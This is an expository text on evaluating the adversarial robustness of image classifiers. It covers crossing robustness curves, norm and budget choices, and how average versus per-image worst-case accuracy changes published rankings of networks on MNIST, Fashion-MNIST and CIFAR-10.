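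The robustness curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) proves that for any two finite, disjoint sets of budgets, there are two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Both classifiers in the construction are perfectly accurate on clean data. Each is a single threshold on a line, and groups of points are placed at distances chosen so that the more robust classifier keeps changing as the budget grows.

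The norm also affects whether curves cross. For a two-class linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve, by a factor that depends on the weights. Going from L2 to L-infinity halves every distance to the boundary for the weights $(1,1,1,1)$ and changes none for $(2,0,0,0)$. Two linear classifiers can therefore have curves that cross in L2 but not in L-infinity, and Risse and colleagues give an example. With a curved decision boundary, changing the norm can also change the shape of the robustness curve. Göpfert and colleagues place points at an L2 distance of 1 from a parabola, so accuracy falls from 100% to zero at a single budget in L2 but in several steps in the other norms.

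Crossings also occur in trained networks. Risse and colleagues compared small CNNs with the same architecture but different training on CIFAR-10, using PGD in L-infinity. These are the accuracies, converted from their error rates:

| Training | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| On attacked images | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| With a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
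| Wide margins, with attacked images | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Training on attacked images ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255, although its last place among the robust methods rests on a single point. All three budgets are within the range papers normally use. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences and found that 12 gave results at only one budget.

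### An MNIST network that is robust in one norm

The CNN that Mądry and colleagues trained on L-infinity attacks in 2017 shows both kinds of reversal on digits. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* compares it with five other classifiers, counting an image as misclassified if any of many attacks succeeded. Two of the five are versions of analysis by synthesis (ABS), which learns a separate generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best fits the image. The thresholded classifiers first turn every pixel black or white, with a cutoff of 0.5.

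| Classifier | L-infinity 0.3 | L2 1.5 | 12 changed pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary training | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| CNN, thresholded | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| 2017 network | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, thresholded | 77% | 39% | 82% |

A different network ranks first in each column. The 2017 network ranks first under L-infinity, fourth under L2 and last when the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount.

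The 2017 network's L-infinity lead also depends on the budget. Half of the test images have a distance below 0.34 for this network and below 0.44 for thresholded ABS, so at a budget of 0.35 the 2017 network has less than 50% accuracy and thresholded ABS has more. The 2017 network was trained at the usual test budget of 0.3, just below the point where its accuracy collapses. Risse and colleagues found a similar bend near the training budget in the curves of two robust CNNs, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST. When training includes attacks, the curve should include budgets above and below the training budget.

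Thresholding the images made ABS more robust under L-infinity, raising its median distance from 0.23 to 0.44, but less robust under L2, where the median distance fell from 2.3 to 1.3. This is because small changes to a black pixel no longer have any effect, while a change of 0.5 turns it fully white. If a comparison thresholds the images for one family but not another, the ranking could reverse between norms for reasons unrelated to the architectures.

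Gradient attacks make the 2017 network look much more robust in L2 than it is. Relying on them would have changed the L2 ranking here, because under DeepFool alone the network leads ABS by 91% to 83%. ABS has no usable gradients, so its DeepFool result uses numerical estimates of them. A reversal in ranking between two norms is convincing only if the attacks are effective in both.

### Equal numbers are not equal strength

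The same $\varepsilon$ does not allow equally large perturbations in different norms, so it is a poor basis for comparing how dangerous the norms are. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) report in *Not So Robust After All* that a ResNet50 trained on L2 attacks kept 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L2 FGM with $\varepsilon=0.25$, but 13% under the L-infinity version with the same $\varepsilon$. They conclude that researchers have underestimated L-infinity attacks.

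The comparison can't support that because it uses a budget of 0.25 in both norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.25 gives an L2 length of 13.9, which is 55 times the L2 budget. Göpfert and colleagues show that at equal $\varepsilon$, the true error rate of every classifier is at least as high in L-infinity as in L2, and at least as high in L2 as in L1, so the result would have had the same direction for any network the team tested.

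That inequality also means that a model robust at some L-infinity budget is robust at the same budget in L2 and L1. This guarantee is of little use on digits, because covering an L2 budget of 1.5 would require robustness at an L-infinity budget of 1.5, which lets the attacker replace the whole image.

A milder form of the problem affects a study of how much clean accuracy networks give up for robustness. In *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 with five weightings of the loss on clean images against the loss on attacked ones. They found a more severe trade-off in L-infinity than in L2. Their default budgets were 0.015 and 0.3, but an L-infinity change of 0.015 can have an L2 length of 0.83, nearly three times the L2 budget. They also found that the trade-off worsens as the L2 budget grows, so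 the difference they attribute to the norm may come partly from attack strength.

### Rankings of 6,466 architectures

Comparisons of a few networks can't show how often rankings change. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested every distinct architecture in a standard collection of 6,466 small CNNs, all trained in the same way. They attacked each one in L-infinity with FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation,

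$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of networks that two tests put in the same order, $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders, and $n$ the number of networks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones $-1$.

On CIFAR-10, rankings agreed more between different budgets of the same attack than between different attacks. The table shows how changing the attack affects a search for good architectures, using accuracies at a budget of 1/255. The first row gives the best result in the whole collection for each test, and these results may come from different networks. The other rows average 100 runs of a search that could check 300 networks.

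| Selection | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each test | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% | 73.61% |
| Search for clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| Search for FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |

A search for networks with high FGSM accuracy found ones within 0.2 points of the best possible FGSM result, but under Auto-PGD at the same budget they were 31 points below the best. Some of the top Auto-PGD scores may come from masked gradients, so the true gap could be smaller. Even so, a ranking by FGSM is a poor guide to a ranking by a stronger attack.

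The ranking also depends on the dataset. Across three colour image datasets, rankings under FGSM were positively correlated, but for the other attacks the correlation was close to zero or negative. A ranking on MNIST may therefore not hold on Fashion-MNIST, so each dataset needs its own test.

These results apply only partly to MLPs, CNNs and recurrent networks. All the networks tested are CNNs for colour images, and many have similar accuracies, so small differences can change their ranking. An MLP and a recurrent network may differ from a CNN by much more, which would make their ranking more stable. Jung and colleagues also did not test any other norm.

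Rank correlation is nearly useless for comparing rankings of only three families. Three families form three pairs, so $\tau$ can only be 1, 1/3, $-1/3$ or $-1$, and two random rankings agree completely one time in six. Reporting the curves is more informative.

### Budgets for digits and for clothes

A budget is unreasonable if it lets the attacker turn an image into one of a different class. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in samples of 10,000 from each dataset. Half that distance is a useful limit because, at that budget, the image halfway between the two originals is within reach of both. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it cannot be robust on both originals.

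| Norm | MNIST, smallest distance | Half | Fashion-MNIST, smallest distance | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| L2 | 3.03 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| L1 | 19.16 | 9.58 | 24.87 | 12.44 |

Images of clothes need smaller budgets than images of digits in L-infinity and L2, but not in L1. The usual MNIST L-infinity budget of 0.3 is below the limit for digits but well above the limit for clothes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) used budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2.0 in L2 and 10 in L1 on MNIST. The L2 and L1 budgets are slightly over the limit for digits, but this does little harm because a small excess affects only the closest pairs of images.

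Networks with ordinary training usually fail well below these limits, so most of the budgets should lie where their accuracy is falling. For digits, earlier results suggest L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02, L2 budgets from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, and L1 budgets from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. For clothes, a sensible starting range for L-infinity is 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, because the accuracy of Durgule's ordinary CNN had already fallen to 0% at 0.1. Choosing the L2 and L1 ranges for clothes requires a pilot run with a minimum-distance attack on one network from each family. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero.

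A fine grid need not take much computation. Minimum-distance attacks give the whole curve from one run. For attacks with a fixed budget, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search to find the smallest budget that fools the network on each image. With 40 budgets above zero, this takes at most six runs per image instead of 40. The search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. FGM can overshoot and fail at a larger budget, so it needs the full grid.

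### Reporting the comparison

A fair report gives each family one curve per norm, uses the same budgets for every family, and states where the curves cross. Each curve should show the average over training seeds and the spread between them. Readers learn more from a statement such as "the CNN leads up to an L-infinity budget of 0.12 and the MLP leads beyond it" than from a table of accuracies at a budget of 0.1.

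Khan and colleagues come close to this in a comparison of classifiers built on one CNN design. They plot results on MNIST at 41 L-infinity budgets, with the spread over five training runs, and describe the main points where the curves cross. They give only average distances for L2, but these still show a difference between norms. On CIFAR-10, their training penalty improved the prototype classifier's L-infinity robustness but left its average L2 distance unchanged at 0.194.

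The budget at which two accuracy curves cross is uncertain. Its standard error is roughly the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies, divided by how fast that difference changes with the budget. Suppose the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, as in the earlier example with five seeds per family, and the difference changes by 1 point for every 0.01 of budget. The crossing then has a standard error of about 0.03, so one measured at 0.12 could easily lie anywhere between 0.06 and 0.18. If PGD's steps are too short to reach the edge of the larger budgets, the crossing may not exist. Rerunning the attack with longer steps at budgets on both sides of the crossing would test this and takes little compute.

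## Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Running FGM, PGD and DeepFool on every network gives three accuracies per network, even at a single norm and budget. To rank the networks, the experimenter has to combine each network's three accuracies into one number. The same network can rank first or last depending on how the experimenter combines them.

### Three summaries and their order

Suppose the experimenter saves the results in a table with one row per test image and one column per attack. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the network labels image $i$ correctly after attack $j$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ images and $m$ attacks, the accuracy under attack $j$ is $a_j=\frac1n\sum_i c_{ij}$, and the three summaries are

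$$A_{\text{average}}=\frac1m\sum_{j}a_j,\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\min_j a_j,\qquad A_{\text{image}}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_j c_{ij}.$$

Average attack accuracy is the mean of a classifier's accuracies under the individual attacks, and worst-attack accuracy is the lowest of them. Per-image worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack.

Each summary is at most as large as the one before. The smallest of several numbers can't exceed their mean, so $A_{\text{worst}}\le A_{\text{average}}$. An image classified correctly under every attack is also classified correctly under any single attack $k$, so $\min_j c_{ij}\le c_{ik}$ for every image, and averaging over the images gives $A_{\text{image}}\le a_k$. This holds for every attack, including the one with the lowest accuracy, so $A_{\text{image}}\le A_{\text{worst}}$.

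If every attack stays within the budget, the true robust accuracy $R$ is at most $A_{\text{image}}$, because an image that no allowed perturbation can fool survives every attack in the table:

$$R\;\le\;A_{\text{image}}\;\le\;A_{\text{worst}}\;\le\;A_{\text{average}} .$$

All three figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the per-image figure is the tightest. Adding another attack cannot raise the two worst-case figures, but it can raise the average. For example, random noise changes very few predictions, so including it raises every network's average accuracy.

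Goodfellow illustrates the difference with two images and two attacks that each fool a different image. Accuracy is 50% under each attack, so the average and worst-attack accuracy are both 50%. But each image is fooled by one of the attacks, so the per-image accuracy is 0%. With 100 images and 100 such attacks, the average and worst-attack accuracy rise to 99%, while the per-image accuracy is still 0%.

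### Attack bundling

An attacker can use a different method on each image, so Goodfellow recommends attack bundling, which means running every attack on every image and keeping whichever altered image fools the network. The lowest accuracy in a table is enough to show that a defence has failed, but not that it works. Averaging the accuracies across attacks is even worse. In one of Goodfellow's invented tables, three attacks cause error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. The mean accuracy is 62%, although an attacker who picks the third attack defeats the network almost every time.

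Bundling attacks requires no new runs if the experimenter has saved each attack's result for every image. PGD with random restarts is already a bundle of runs. Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting the worst case for each image.

Worst-case accuracy drops further when the attacks differ more from one another. Goodfellow combined a 40-step PGD attack, a 1,000-step PGD attack and random noise against an MNIST network at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The combination was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against running many nearly identical attacks.

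Some comparisons can stop early because more attacks can only lower the per-image accuracy. Scionis and colleagues compare a new network, attacked with 4,000 passes per image, with an established one attacked with 12,000. If the new network's accuracy curve is already below the other's, further attacks on the new network can't reverse the order.

Bundling assumes that the attacker can try many attacks and see which one works. An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the network can't do this, and an attacker who sees the image only at the last moment, like the row-by-row attacker of Deka and colleagues, often can't either. A service may also ban accounts that appear to be testing attacks, and a network with random layers may change its answer when the attacker sends the chosen image again.

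Goodfellow partly answers these objections. A white-box attacker can test every image on a private copy of the network. If the network's output is random, the attacker can run each image several times and choose the one that works best overall. An attacker without access to the network can choose the image that fools the most substitute networks. In a white-box comparison of MLPs, CNNs and recurrent networks, the assumption holds by design.

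When an experimenter trains several networks from different seeds, they should compute worst-case accuracy across the attacks for each network and then average the results. Counting an image as lost when any of the networks mislabels it would measure something different, because a real attacker faces only one network.

### How one published ranking turns over

The five-network comparison whose flaws came up earlier shows how much the summary can matter. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, report clean accuracies and the change under each attack. Adding the two gives these MNIST accuracies in per cent:

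| Network | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | 93 | 0 | 60.3 | 0 |
| VGG11 | 92 | 81 | 3 | 58.7 | 3 |
| LeNet | 80 | 90 | −2 | 56.0 | −2 |
| MLP | 24 | 59 | 1 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Simple CNN | 12 | 10 | 24 | 15.3 | 10 |

Simple CNN has the lowest mean accuracy, 45 points below MobileNetV2's, but the highest worst-case accuracy. It keeps both positions if clean accuracy is calculated from the paper's clean error rates for all five networks. LeNet's accuracy after DeepFool is then 1% instead of an impossible −2%, because its 6% error rate implies a clean accuracy of 94%, while the accuracy column lists 91%.

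The cause is DeepFool, which has no perturbation budget and so reduces the lowest accuracy of every network except Simple CNN to near zero. Simple CNN's lowest accuracy comes from PGD, because DeepFool left it at 24%. That 24% suggests the attack failed, possibly because Zarras et al. used an overshoot of 0.000001. If DeepFool had worked on Simple CNN too, the lowest accuracies of all five networks would have been close to zero, with no meaningful ranking among them.

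Without the DeepFool column, the reversal disappears, and average and worst-case accuracy rank the networks in the same order. In the order of the table, the means of the FGSM and PGD accuracies are 90.5, 86.5, 85, 41.5 and 11, and the lower of the two accuracies is 88, 81, 80, 24 and 10.

For attacks without a budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the perturbation instead of the success rate. To include DeepFool in a worst-case figure, the experimenter can count only the perturbations that fit the budget, as Tramèr and Boneh do for other unbounded attacks.

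On Fashion-MNIST, the same calculation gives no such reversal:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 33 | 63 | 11 | 35.7 | 11 |
| LeNet | 39 | 57 | 10 | 35.3 | 10 |
| Simple CNN | 25 | 44 | 6 | 25.0 | 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19 | 9 | 30 | 19.3 | 9 |
| VGG11 | 27 | 13 | 9 | 16.3 | 9 |

The MLP ranks first and LeNet second on both average and worst-case accuracy, but they differ by at most one percentage point on each. Simple CNN ranks third on average accuracy and last on worst-case accuracy, although only 5 points separate the highest and lowest worst-case accuracies. DeepFool distorts this table as well. Without it, the MLP and LeNet tie at an average of 48%, and LeNet has the higher worst-case accuracy, at 39% compared with 33% for the MLP.

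### Bounds from a published table

Papers often give the accuracy under each attack but not the result for each image. The per-image figure is then unknown, but it must lie within a range:

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_j(1-a_j)\Big)\;\le\;A_{\text{image}}\;\le\;\min_j a_j .$$

Attack $j$ fools a share $1-a_j$ of the images. Worst-case accuracy is at its lower bound when no two attacks fool the same image, so the shares add up. It is at its upper bound when the most successful attack fools every image that any other attack fools.

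VGG11 correctly classified 92% of the MNIST images under FGSM and 81% under PGD. It therefore misclassified 8% and 19% respectively, and between 19% and 27% under at least one of the attacks, which puts the per-image accuracy between 73% and 81%. VGG11 also misclassified 4% of the clean images. If neither attack corrected any of these, they count in both the 8% and the 19%. VGG11 then misclassified at most 23% of the images under at least one attack, and the per-image accuracy is at least 77%.

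The first version of the bound, which doesn't need that assumption, gives these ranges for FGSM and PGD on MNIST:

| Network | Per-image accuracy |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81% to 88% |
| VGG11 | 73% to 81% |
| LeNet | 70% to 80% |
| MLP | 0% to 24% |
| Simple CNN | 0% to 10% |

MobileNetV2 therefore does at least as well as VGG11 and better than LeNet, apart from rounding. The table isn't enough to rank VGG11 against LeNet, or the MLP against Simple CNN. The bounds hold only if both attacks used the same test images, and they don't account for images that a stronger PGD attack would have made the models misclassify.

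The range widens quickly as attacks are added. If two attacks each leave accuracy at 80%, the per-image figure is between 60% and 80%. With five such attacks, it could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. A paper can remove this uncertainty by publishing its table of zeros and ones.

### Worst cases across norms

The same summaries apply when the attacker may choose the norm. Each norm has its own budget, and union accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly whichever norm the attacker uses. Tramèr and Boneh measured this on 1,000 MNIST images, with budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. They retrained the CNN design of Mądry and colleagues in several ways. Their accuracy for each norm already counts an image as correct only if the network labels it correctly under every attack they used in that norm.

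| Trained on attacks in | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 38.2% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 46.7% | 0.4% |
| All three norms | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 63.0% | 49.9% |
| The worst of the three for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.4% | 52.4% |

The network trained on L2 attacks has a higher average accuracy than the one trained on L-infinity attacks, but its union accuracy is only 0.4%, because an attacker can almost always succeed by switching to L-infinity. The last two networks are much better by both measures. Their union accuracies differ by 2.5 points, but this is weak evidence that either training method is better, since there is only one network of each kind.

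Tramèr and Boneh suggest that most images are robust either to every kind of perturbation or to none. Their MNIST results support this only loosely. For the last network in the table, between 19% and 33% of the images must have been robust to attacks in one or two norms but not all three. Their best CIFAR-10 network fits the claim better. Its accuracy was 65.7% under L-infinity attacks, 62.5% under L1 attacks and 61.1% when an image had to withstand both, so at most 6% of the images were robust in one norm but not the other.

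Even union accuracy does not account for attackers who mix methods. Tramèr and Boneh also trained an MNIST network to resist both L-infinity changes and small rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one kind of change for each image, but 62.6% when the attacker could split the perturbation budget between them. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

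Maini and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with the same three budgets, more attacks and ten restarts for most of them. They also proposed a training method called multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step, its attack tries one move in each norm, projects each result back into that norm's budget and keeps the one with the highest loss. Their accuracies under 15 separate attacks make it possible to compare all three summaries:

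| Training | Average of 15 attacks | Worst attack | Per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 70.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| L2 attacks | 64.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| All three norms | 75.5% | 45.4% | 34.9% |
| The worst of the three for each image | 73.9% | 51.0% | 42.1% |
| MSD | 76.6% | 62.7% | 58.4% |

The MSD network beats the one trained on L-infinity attacks by only 6.6 points in average accuracy, but by 54.7 points in per-image accuracy. The third and fourth networks also swap ranks between the first column and the other two. The average hides these differences partly because several of the 15 attacks are weak. Under Gaussian noise, for example, every network in the table kept at least 97% accuracy.

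Testing with only FGM, PGD and DeepFool can greatly overstate worst-case accuracy, as it would for the network trained on L-infinity attacks. That network kept 94.9% accuracy under FGSM and 90.3% under PGD, both in L-infinity, and 93.0% under DeepFool in L2. By the bounds above, its per-image accuracy over those three attacks was at least 78%. With more attacks included, that figure fell to 3.7%, mostly because of gradient-free attacks in L1 and L2.

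Even the MSD result depended on the strength of the attacks. The same network scored 58.4% in Maini and colleagues' own evaluation and 65.2% when they imitated the smaller set of attacks that Tramèr and Boneh had used, without restarts. Worst-case figures from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the attacks match.

### MultiRobustBench and later results

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack, including some outside the three norms, such as colour shifts and elastic distortions. They used 20 strengths of each kind, or 180 attacks in all. Because some attacks are harder to resist than others, they divided each network's accuracy under an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack, then multiplied by 100.

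The best average score was 67.76, and a different network had the best worst-attack score, 3.30. The three networks with the best worst-attack scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. A worst-attack score of 3.30 means that at least one attack reduced the network's accuracy to 3.3% or less, while random guessing would give 10%.

This worst case is a network's lowest accuracy under any single attack. Its accuracy would be the same or lower if an image counted as correct only when the network classified it correctly under all 180 attacks. The worst case also depends heavily on how extreme the strongest setting is, since a single attack at its highest strength can determine a network's score. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-attack score, and they traced the decline to the elastic distortions.

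More recent measurements show the same split between average and worst-case accuracy. Scionis and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks at budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. One network, trained only on L-infinity attacks, had accuracies of 7.8%, 62.7% and 66.7%, in that order. Another, which Maini and colleagues had trained on all three norms, had 40.3%, 58.9% and 36.0%. The averages are almost equal, at 45.7% and 45.1%. But union accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm, as *S2O* (2026) points out, so it is at most 7.8% for the first network and 36.0% for the second.

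Progress on union accuracy has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains several subnetworks and combines them according to the input. It reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 39.65% on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100. MSD, a method from 2019, reaches 15.21% and 35.84%.

### When an average is useful

An average is the right summary if the defender knows how often each attack occurs. Dai and colleagues include this case in their framework. If attack $j$ accounts for a share $w_j$ of all attacks and the model's accuracy under it is $a_j$, the expected accuracy is $\sum_j w_j a_j$. For VGG11 on MNIST, if 90% of attacks use FGSM and 10% use PGD, the expected accuracy is $0.9\times92+0.1\times81=90.9\%$. This could be a sensible forecast for a system whose attackers all run the same existing scripts.

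Published averages usually give every attack in the table equal weight, rather than weighting each by how often attackers use it. Adding a second version of PGD therefore gives PGD twice the weight of any other attack. Weights based on usage can also soon go out of date, because attackers may switch to PGD if it works on a network and FGSM doesn't.

A defender who knows nothing about future attackers could treat all attacks as equally likely, which favors average accuracy, but has an equally good reason to prepare for a competent attacker, which favors worst-case accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh consider the average the clearest way to show how a network gains robustness in one norm while losing it in another, but they prefer the per-image worst case for security.

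*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) raises a different objection, that training on worst-case perturbations is overly conservative. It proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires the right answer with high probability over the perturbations instead of for every one. This suits a camera with random sensor noise, where a very rare failure may be acceptable, but it's a poor fit for a white-box attacker, who searches for those rare failures. It also doesn't justify averaging FGM, PGD and DeepFool, because three deliberate searches are not a random sample of perturbations.

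At a large attack budget, an ordinary MLP, CNN and recurrent network could all have a per-image worst-case accuracy of 0% and still differ in average accuracy. That difference would come from whichever attacks were too weak to fool every image. Lowering the budget until the worst-case accuracies differ gives a more meaningful ranking than comparing the averages.

The separate accuracies still help detect gradient masking, and Goodfellow also accepts this use. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing the attacks image by image, because a gradient-free attack should succeed on very few images where a gradient attack fails. The saved table of zeros and ones is enough to count these images.
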